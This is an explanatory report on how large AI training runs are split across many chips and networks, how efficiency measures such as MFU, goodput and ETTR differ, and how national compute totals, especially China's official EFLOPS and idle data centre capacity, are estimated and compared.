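# How distributed and mixed hardware affects large-scale AI training

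## How a large training run uses many chips at once

Large-scale AI training fits a model with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to a very large body of text or other data. No single chip could hold such a model or finish the arithmetic in a useful time, so developers run one job on thousands of AI chips, mostly Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs. The job's speed depends on much more than the number of chips.

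Companies and governments often state their holdings in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Suppose two owners each report a million, but one has a single model of chip on one campus, while the other has four generations of chip from two makers, spread over thirty sites with different operators. The second owner might be able to give a single training run only a fraction of the computing power that the first could, because the chips in a run have to exchange data while they work.

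### One step, from data to update

Training proceeds in steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data, cut into tokens (word fragments, in the case of text), through the model's layers to get predictions. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the real data. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter and how strongly the error responds. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Nvidia model on about a trillion tokens in 158,900 steps, each on 768 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

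Developers would have to split this work even if speed didn't matter, because a large model's training state doesn't fit in one chip's memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, gives figures for Llama 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Training it takes about 810 GB for parameters, 1,620 GB for gradients and 4,860 GB for the optimiser's running records. Activations, the intermediate results saved from the forward pass for the backward pass, take another 5,575 GB. The total is about 12.9 TB. An Nvidia GB300 has roughly 298 GB of fast memory, so one copy of the training state needs at least 44 of them.

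### Four ways to split the work

In **data parallelism**, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. Each copy computes its own gradients, and the copies must then combine them so that all make the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, a collective operation (a standard exchange among a group of chips) that leaves every chip with the sum of what all the chips held.

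Chips usually combine their gradients in two steps. With four chips, for example, each chip divides its gradients into four blocks. Chip 1 collects the first block from every chip and adds them up, chip 2 does the same with the second block, and so on. This step is called a reduce-scatter. Each chip then sends its summed block to the other three, which is called an all-gather. In the common ring version, each chip sends roughly twice the size of its gradients, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora*, and that amount barely changes as more chips join.

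JAX's *All About Rooflines* gives a basic estimate of the time this takes, which is bytes divided by bandwidth. Suppose one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model occupies 128 chips. Each chip then has about 12.7 GB of gradients and sends about 25 GB per step, which takes half a second at 50 GB/s and four seconds at an eighth of that bandwidth. But much of this time need not slow the run, because the chips can start sending the gradients of one layer while they still compute those of earlier layers. Only communication that outlasts the computation lengthens the step. Data parallelism therefore tolerates slow links fairly well, at least within a data centre company's network. Avraham and colleagues estimate that over a home internet connection, a single such exchange takes tens of minutes for a model of a few billion parameters.

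A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters on each chip. The chips gather each layer's full parameters just before using them, and repeat this for every microbatch, a small portion of a batch. Fan and colleagues calculate that FSDP moves 1.5 times as much data for each microbatch as plain data parallelism moves in a whole step.

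**Tensor parallelism** splits the calculation inside a single layer. Each chip holds part of a large matrix and computes a partial result, and the chips then combine their results through an all-reduce of activations. The next calculation needs the combined result, so the chips are mostly idle during the exchange. The feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each layer, needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass for every microbatch. A model with 100 layers and 16 microbatches per step therefore needs 3,200 all-reduces per step in those blocks alone, compared with a single round of gradient exchange. For this reason, developers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links they have, usually inside one server or rack.

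**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive groups of layers on different groups of chips. The first group of chips processes a microbatch, sends its activations to the next group, and starts on another microbatch. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the size of each point-to-point transfer between neighbouring stages as microbatch size × sequence length × hidden size × bytes per number, where the hidden size is the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has a hidden size of 7,168, so one sequence of 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number produces a transfer of about 59 MB. That is modest, but it recurs for every microbatch, and any transfer that the chips cannot overlap with computation delays the stages waiting for it. Chips also sit idle while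 the pipeline fills at the start of a step and drains at the end.

**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have become standard at large sizes. Most layers of these models have many small sub-networks (experts) in place of one large block, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are used to process any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so this design greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts still have to be stored in memory.

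Developers place different experts on different chips. In each expert layer, the router picks experts for every token, the chips send the token to those experts, and the experts process it and send back their results. Sending and returning are both all-to-all exchanges, in which each chip sends different data to each of the others. A DeepSeek-V3 token goes to eight routed experts, so up to eight copies of its activations go out and up to eight results return at each expert layer. That is up to sixteen times the data the token adds to one pipeline transfer. Nvidia's engineers found that without optimisation these exchanges can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when its experts span several servers. *HybridEP* (2025) also describes expert parallelism as far more sensitive to network conditions than data or pipeline parallelism.

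Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 405B on 16,384 H100s with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a fourth method that splits long sequences into parts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with pipeline parallelism and 64-way expert parallelism. It did not use tensor parallelism, partly because its chips had reduced link speed inside each server.

### Networks in layers

The method used on each link depends on the network's speed, which drops with every layer outward. The table's bandwidths inside and between racks come from Fan and colleagues and from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's account of a training run on GB300 chips. The latency multiples are for Meta's network and come from *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). The remaining figures come from *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026), by Li, Golden and colleagues, also at Meta. A zone here is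 a block of racks within a building. Oversubscription is the ratio of what a shared link can carry to what the chips could send over it, so at 1:8 each chip gets about an eighth of its full rate when all send at once.

| Link | Bandwidth | Distance | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a rack | 900 GB/s per chip in each direction | metres | lowest |
| Between racks in a zone | 50–100 GB/s per chip | within a building | 7 times that in a rack |
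| Between zones | oversubscription of 1:2 to 1:4 | about 5 km | 20–30 µs; 15 times that in a rack |
| Between buildings in a region | oversubscription of 1:3 to 1:8 | tens of km, up to about 100 | 50 µs or more; 30 times that in a rack |
| Between regions | oversubscription of 1:8 or worse | hundreds of km | 100 µs to several ms |

The figures come from different fleets, so they describe the general hierarchy better than any single network. The drop at the edge of the rack is already a factor of 9 to 18. Li and colleagues keep tensor and expert parallelism within a single zone, and use pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. But for mixture-of-experts models, whose gradients cover every expert, they find that pipeline parallelism can be better for the outermost links.

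### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Nearly all large runs use synchronous training, in which every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. This keeps all copies of the model identical and makes the run behave like one enormous machine, but each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. If 9,999 chips finish a step in 10 seconds and one needs 12, the step takes 12 seconds and the other chips are idle for a sixth of that time. A chip that stops altogether stops the job. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an account of training at ByteDance, reports that a single straggler (a chip or machine slower than the rest) slowed jobs of tens of thousands of GPUs.

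Dividing the work unevenly has the same effect as using uneven chips. Fan and colleagues profiled a four-stage pipeline on 256 identical GPUs in which the last stage took 20% longer to compute than the average stage. The chips in the first stage spent 29% of each step on pipeline transfers and waiting. With perfectly balanced stages, the idle time from filling and draining the pipeline would have been 4.5%.

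### MFU, goodput and ETTR

Engineers use several measures for the gap between peak speed and useful work. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second.) Goodput, in the sense most useful for judging a fleet, is the share of allocated chip time that goes into training steps that count, so it excludes time lost to faults, restarts and repeated work. The effective training time ratio, or ETTR, is productive training time divided by wall-clock time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and reports an ETTR of 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

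Suppose a training run is allocated 1,000 chips for 100 hours, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Faults and repeated work use up 20 of those hours. The run makes progress in the other 80, but 100 chips are out for repair and the remaining 900 run at 40% of peak.

- ETTR = 80 / 100 = 80%
- Goodput = (80 × 900) / (100 × 1,000) = 72%
- MFU = 40%
- Useful arithmetic = 72% × 40% = 28.8% of peak, or about 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP out of 3.6 × 10^23

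That last figure is the fleet's usable capacity for this run. If a slower network halves MFU, the output also halves, but ETTR and goodput don't change. Multiplying all three measures together would count the same 20 lost hours twice, because ETTR and goodput both account for them.

The difference between wall-clock time and chip time matters most for systems that can keep training when some chips are unavailable. A Google team simulated 1.2 million chips in eight groups that could train independently (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Some part of the system was training essentially 100% of the time, but goodput was 88%.

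Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% in steady running, but speed recovered gradually after each restart, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level. These warm-ups lowered average MFU to 18%. Reflection's goodput of 77.0% doesn't reflect this slowdown, because it counts a slow step as fully productive as long as the run keeps it. Multiplying average MFU by goodput gives about 14% of peak. An estimate from model size and training data is close to this. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 13% of what the chips could have done at peak in 21.9 days.

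MFU also depends on the model and the choice of peak. Jiang and colleagues reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a 175-billion-parameter model without experts, which is easier on the network. Fan and colleagues got 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip from 12,288 GB300s. Dividing that by the 16-bit peak that Reflection uses would give an MFU of 47%, but their benchmarks run in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is higher, so the result would not be comparable with Reflection's MFU.

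Goodput is the least standard of these terms. Reflection measures it as a share of wall-clock time, so it is closer to ByteDance's ETTR. That time includes 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work; without them, Reflection's goodput would be about 83%. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) defines overall goodput as the product of three others: scheduling goodput (how much of the fleet's chip time goes to jobs that have all their chips at once), runtime goodput (how much of that time produces saved progress) and program goodput (how close the running code comes to peak speed, which is nearly MFU). If those were 95%, 90% and 40%, the overall goodput would be 34%, and any of the four numbers could correctly be called "goodput".

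Papers also define ETTR differently. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, count time in the queue as lost and use "goodput" only for the output of a whole cluster. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing (saving the state of the run) and recovery time, so a long wait for chips would not change its ETTR. Percentages from different organisations are hard to compare unless both the numerator and the denominator are known.

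The difference between the two owners with a million H100-equivalents each comes from distance, mixed chips and uneven operation. Chips that are far apart exchange data over links with less bandwidth and more delay, and any communication time they can't overlap with computation lowers MFU. Mixed chips finish equal shares of work at different times, so the faster ones wait unless the developers divide the work to match. Some sites also have more faults, slower repairs or more stragglers than others, and in a synchronous run the worst-run site delays all the others.

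## What a total compute figure counts

A total compute figure, such as "a million H100-equivalents", is the sum of the peak speeds of all the chips that a company, country or programme holds. Analysts or officials estimate this sum rather than measure it. They estimate how many chips of each model there are, multiply by the speed on the maker's specification sheet, and add up the results. They have to make choices about both the counts and the speeds, so totals for the same country can differ by a factor of two even if nobody has made a mistake.

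### How analysts count the chips

Most international comparisons start from sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, explains in its *Methodology* how it estimates chip sales for Nvidia, the largest seller. It takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models with the help of the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. A statement by Nvidia's chief executive provides a good check on the result. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

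Other makers disclose less. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts, whose estimates differ. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000 Ascend AI chips, mostly the 910B model. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs that year.

Sales show how fast the world's supply of AI chips is growing, but not where the chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines customs records with estimates of China's own production and reports that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. However, trading partners' customs records don't always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap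 as consistent with smuggling.

Satellite images and power data work best for single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses successive satellite images to track a campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch counts a building as operational when the structure is complete and its cooling fans appear to be turning. It then estimates power from the cooling equipment and converts that into chips, which gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents for August 2026. Companies sometimes disclose their power directly. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

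Those two estimates imply 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent at Horinger and 1.1 kW for OpenAI. Much of the difference comes from Huawei's chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than recent Nvidia ones. The amount of compute in a gigawatt therefore depends on the chips used. It also depends on whether the gigawatt refers to the chips alone or the whole data centre, which draws roughly twice the chips' rated power.

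Governments can also gather figures from the operators themselves. China publishes a national total every few months.

### The main totals

The world figures below come from Epoch's sales data, and the two national shares from its customs work. The estimate of 2.8 million comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. EFLOPS means 10^18 operations per second.

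| Total | Date | Method | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, chips sold | end of 2025 | revenue and prices | about 20 million H100-equivalents |
| World, chips running | end of 2025 | sales one or two quarters earlier | 16 or 12 million |
| United States | 2022 to 2026 | customs and production data | 72% of the world's AI compute |
| China | 2022 to 2026 | customs and production data | about 10% |
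| China, with rented chips abroad | about the end of 2025 | count of purchases, smuggling, production and cloud projects | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| China, official | September 2026 | government figure | 2,592 EFLOPS |

A world total goes out of date quickly. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. Epoch finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held through 2026, chipmakers would add about 33 million more, for a total above 50 million.

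Estimates of national shares have changed less than the stock, but they don't all measure the same thing. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites earlier Epoch estimates of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, roughly a fivefold gap. Epoch's newer shares put the gap at about sevenfold. Tao also reports that RAND, an American research institute, estimated a US advantage of up to tenfold, but only for high-performance GPU clusters.

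ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch's share is lower, at 10%, mainly because ChinaTalk includes chips outside China. ChinaTalk puts 1.8 million inside the country, made up of about 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese-made chips and 452,000 from smuggled chips. The remaining million are in other countries, where Chinese firms rent them through the cloud. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

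A companion article at ChinaTalk started from demand and also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the article's total depends on an assumed usage rate. The article estimated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of the national fleet is in use at any moment. Assuming 10% would raise the total to 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would lower it to 1.9 million.

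Totals like these suit broad questions about national advantage, and policy analysts use them that way. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch's cluster data to compare countries and treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The Council on Foreign Relations uses chip production totals to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. It is easy to pick the wrong total for questions about a particular developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI barely appears in it, even though it has access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

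### Converting three chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the usual formula. Divide a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. (In an 8-bit format each number takes up eight bits. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication and doesn't skip zeros.)

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 each of Nvidia's H20, Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. For comparison, an H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in this format, and its memory delivers 3.35 TB/s.

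| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | H100-equivalents in 100,000 chips | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | H100-equivalents if memory bandwidth were the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 296 | 15,000 | 4.0 | 119,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 76,000 | 3.2 | 96,000 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 227,000 | 8.0 | 239,000 |

By the standard formula, the 300,000 chips make 318,000 H100-equivalents, but the total depends on which rating is used for each chip. Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, not 2.27, because it uses the chip's higher rating in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Using Epoch's ratio would add 23,000 H100-equivalents to the total.

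The H20 shows how much an H100-equivalent count can miss by leaving out memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally, and they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to its total. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would add nearly 1.8 million. The lower figure is more accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. But answering users' requests depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for that work.

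H100-equivalents ignore the network as well. The H800, another export version, counts as one H100 even though Nvidia reduced its link speed. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism on these chips. A 910C counts as 0.76 whether it exchanges data over a standard PCIe 4.0 connection at 64 GB/s or over Huawei's much faster custom network.

Specification sheets can also overstate the performance of some chips more than others. In DeepSeek's tests, which Blablová and Rahman cite, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, short of the 76% that its rating implies.

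### Number formats and sparse peaks

A chip has several peak speeds. The H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16 and twice that in the 8-bit format FP8. Nvidia also advertises sparse peaks, which are double these figures. They apply only when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work, and ordinary training rarely meets that condition. One H100 can therefore add anywhere from 989 to 3,958 TFLOP/s to a total, depending on which peak is used.

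Converting to H100-equivalents removes most of this problem, as long as both chips are measured in the same number format. If both run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, the ratio between them stays the same. But some chips run no faster in 8-bit. AMD's MI250X peaks at 383 TFLOP/s in either format, so it counts as 0.39 of an H100 in 16-bit and 0.19 in 8-bit.

A raw total in FLOP/s depends on the number format used. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) reports that Huawei announced the machine as capable of 1,000 EFLOPS in FP4, a 4-bit format, and 524 EFLOPS in FP8 on the same chips.

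### China's official EFLOPS

Many Western analyses quote a figure of 788 EFLOPS, which comes from a speech by Xiong Jijun, China's vice minister of industry and information technology. Xiong gave it as the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2025, at a conference in Datong on 23 August, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The numerical precision, FP16, comes from CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, which published the same figure with that label in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025).

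Officials have since updated the figure several times. The later figures here come from Gao (*报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, 2026), CGTN (2026), Xinhua (2026), and Zhou and Zhao (*我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

| End of | EFLOPS | Stated format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 788 | FP16 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | none |

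The ministry repeated the September figure in late November. The figure is probably FP16 too, since it continues the same series. The stated growth of 146% over a year implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Capacity would then have risen by about half in the final quarter of that year. New construction could explain the jump, but so could late reporting or a wider survey. IDC, a market research firm, had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, a third below the official result.

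CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026 年）* (2026) divides Chinese computing capacity into general, intelligent and supercomputing, and associates the intelligent class with GPUs and similar AI chips. The total for intelligent computing should therefore exclude ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. It includes chips for both training and running models, without separating the two.

Dividing 2,592 EFLOPS by the H100's dense FP16 speed gives 2.6 million H100s. If some operators report sparse peaks, the true equivalent is lower, down to 1.3 million if all of them do. The 2.6 million isn't directly comparable with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which is for an earlier date and includes a million chips abroad. It is fairer to compare ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China with the official total for December 2025, which was 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.6 million H100s. These are close enough to suggest that the official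 figure is roughly a sum of dense FP16 peaks. But uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone could change ChinaTalk's number by several hundred thousand, and a sales count includes chips not yet installed. Dividing the official total by a world total based on sales therefore won't give a reliable national share.

A total of peak FP16 compute isn't comparable to a score on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. A TOP500 score is the measured speed of a single machine solving a large system of equations in a 64-bit format. An H100 peaks at about 67 TFLOP/s in that format, so a score of one EFLOPS would take at least 15,000 of them. One EFLOPS of peak FP16 compute takes about 1,000 H100s, which can be in different provinces.

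The official series is most useful for tracking China's growth by the country's own measure. The ministry uses it for planning and has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

### Announced, shipped, installed and powered

That target is announced capacity, which may arrive late or never. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares two projects. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", but a year later nobody had started building. Also in June 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200s.

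Chips that have shipped may not be in a data centre yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers. Installation takes further time, which for the cloud provider CoreWeave fell from about three months in early 2025 to only weeks by the end of that year. Because sales are growing so fast, even short delays greatly reduce the total in operation. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents shipped worldwide, 16 million would be operating if the delay were one quarter, and 12 million if it were two.

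A building can be complete before its chips are running. At Horinger, Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch didn't count it as operational until May 2026. Operators also may not fill every rack. Epoch assumes that a planned building with room for 100,000 chips will hold 76,000, based on the area's reported occupancy rate of 76%.

Powered capacity at a named site is the most useful of these totals for judging a training run, and satellite and power estimates are usually the closest public evidence for it. A national total of powered chips would still include many that no single user can access. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported that at the end of 2025 China's national computing platform could monitor 857 of the official 1,590 EFLOPS but dispatch work to only 96.

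## How much of the counted hardware one run can be given

A chip can be installed, powered and working but still be unavailable to a particular training run. Another company may own it or have rented it for years ahead, or it may be busy answering users' requests. It may also be in a data centre that is too small for the job or lacks the staff and software for a large run. Every country's total includes such chips, and China's includes a great many because companies and local governments there rushed to build data centres in 2023 and 2024 and then struggled to fill them.

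### Owners, tenants and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All except Meta rent out some of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon.

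A developer can't use a data centre that it has rented out in full. In 2026 xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. Those chips are still listed under SpaceX when hardware is counted by owner, but xAI can't train on them while the contract lasts.

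Owners also divide chips among their own businesses. Google had roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the largest fleet in the world. About half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between Google DeepMind (its main AI laboratory) and internal uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind's share at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

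Even a laboratory's own share is mostly unavailable for its largest training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models. If that was also true in 2025, final runs would have received less than a quarter of the total. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, so its final runs together would have had under 440,000, spread over several sites.

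These shares can change. A lab that wants a bigger run can postpone experiments, but it can't easily take chips from a service with around a billion users.

### Blocks too small for the job

An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, has described three kinds of "10,000-GPU cluster" in China, according to Chinese press coverage relayed by ChinaTalk. In a "fake" cluster, one company spreads its 10,000 chips across several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. A "pseudo" cluster has all its chips in one data centre, but the operator divides them among different models. Only a "true" cluster has the network, scheduling software and fault handling to train a single model on all 10,000. If the chips are the same, all three kinds add the same amount to a national total.

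The smallest useful cluster depends on the work. CAICT, the Chinese government research institute, considers a high-end cluster of 10,000 chips necessary to pretrain a large foundation model. It considers a centre of about 100 PFLOPS, roughly 100 H100s at their 16-bit peak, enough to serve models or to train ones with around ten billion parameters or fewer. The capacity of these small centres therefore can't simply be added to a frontier run.

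Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In reply, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly linked in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 of the newest, split among several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of frontier models. ChinaTalk chose the numbers to make its point, so they aren't evidence about any real country, but the example shows that countries with equal totals can differ sixfold in the number of chips a developer would most want for one run.

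### China's building boom

China began planning for scattered data centres before the AI boom. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, announced Eastern Data, Western Computing. The programme called for ten data centre clusters in eight regions, at a cost that the commission put at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

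The programme was meant to send less urgent work to western provinces, where power was cheap and the climate cool, and to keep work that needed an instant response in the east. Solar power in the west could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how local governments then competed for projects with subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rent. Shaanxi, which was not one of the chosen regions, built 22 large data centres hoping to join the programme.

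Many western sites lacked the fibre-optic links to move large volumes of data, and had trouble attracting skilled staff and local customers. Distance from customers matters less for training than for serving, but a training centre still needs people who can keep thousands of chips working together.

The AI boom brought a second wave of building. In 2023 Chinese companies rushed to develop their own large models, and some paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for chips. Developers announced more than 500 data centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024. Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, found at least 30 local tenders for AI computing centres in the first ten months of 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan. Many buyers had never run such a centre. One expert told TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, that speculators had put chips in whatever data centre they could find without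 dealing with stability or faults.

Demand for training then fell. TMTPost reported that only about 10% of the developers of China's 188 approved models were still training by October 2024, though ChinaTalk cautions that the outlet gave no source. Too many buyers and too few serious training projects explain the start of the glut better than DeepSeek's R1 model, which Sixth Tone blames for much of it. R1 matched a leading OpenAI model with far less computing, but Caijing and TMTPost were already writing about idle centres in November 2024, two months before it came out.

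### Where the 80% figure comes from

The best-known figure from this period is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Caiwei Chen reported it in English in MIT Technology Review in March 2025, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The article did not explain how the figure was calculated. The figure covers only new capacity, and "up to" makes it an upper limit, not an average.

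An idle share of 80% was plausible for China's emptiest data centres in early 2025, but probably too high for the country as a whole. TMTPost estimated that China's AI computing centres provided 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 (one card-hour is one AI chip available for an hour) and that customers used 560 million of them, which leaves about two-thirds idle. The sample was large, equivalent to about 390,000 chips available around the clock, but it can't have covered all of China's fleet. The Strategist reports utilisation as low as 20 to 30% at some data centres in western China, which would leave 70 to 80% idle.

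Chen reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, which suggests that there was a surplus of good chips as well as poor ones.

### How full the centres are in 2026

Rents have since started rising in the region around Beijing, where an H100 server cost 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026 and 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). A few months of prices don't establish a lasting trend, and in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the wider market.

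The latest official utilisation figure is 71.4%, for June 2026. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) gives this as the rack utilisation rate for all of China's computing facilities, so it measures how full the racks are, not how heavily the chips are used. It also covers facilities with ordinary servers. The figure is therefore not an update to TMTPost's one-third, though it can look like one because some reports, including B360 Nepal's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*, drop the word "rack".

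Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports a proposal made at a November 2026 conference by Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company. He proposes measuring three separate rates: how many chips are in racks, how many of those have been allocated to customers, and how many are doing productive work. If 71.4% of chips were in racks, customers had rented 80% of those, and the rented chips did productive work half the time, only about 29% of all chips would be working at any moment. The 71.4% is an official figure for racks, not chips, and the other two numbers are assumptions, so the example shows only that chips can be idle even when racks are full.

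Market reports describe both unused computing capacity and a shortage in China. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced capacity while some lower-tier capacity goes unused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch with demand. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, map more than 24 GW of Chinese data centres and find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute the vacancy to an industry that grew by serving many small customers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes from visits to Chinese developers in 2026 that a shortage of compute is holding them back.

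The best chips in China appear to be in heavy use, and most of the idle ones are probably of little help to a frontier run, so it would be wrong to subtract 80% from a current Chinese total.

### Estimating China's compute from its workloads

ChinaTalk instead estimates the total from the demand side, by adding up the work that Chinese chips do.

| Quantity | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
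| Chips running at any moment to serve users | sum of estimated uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for serving | 237,000 ÷ 55% utilisation | 431,000 |
| Chips dedicated to training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

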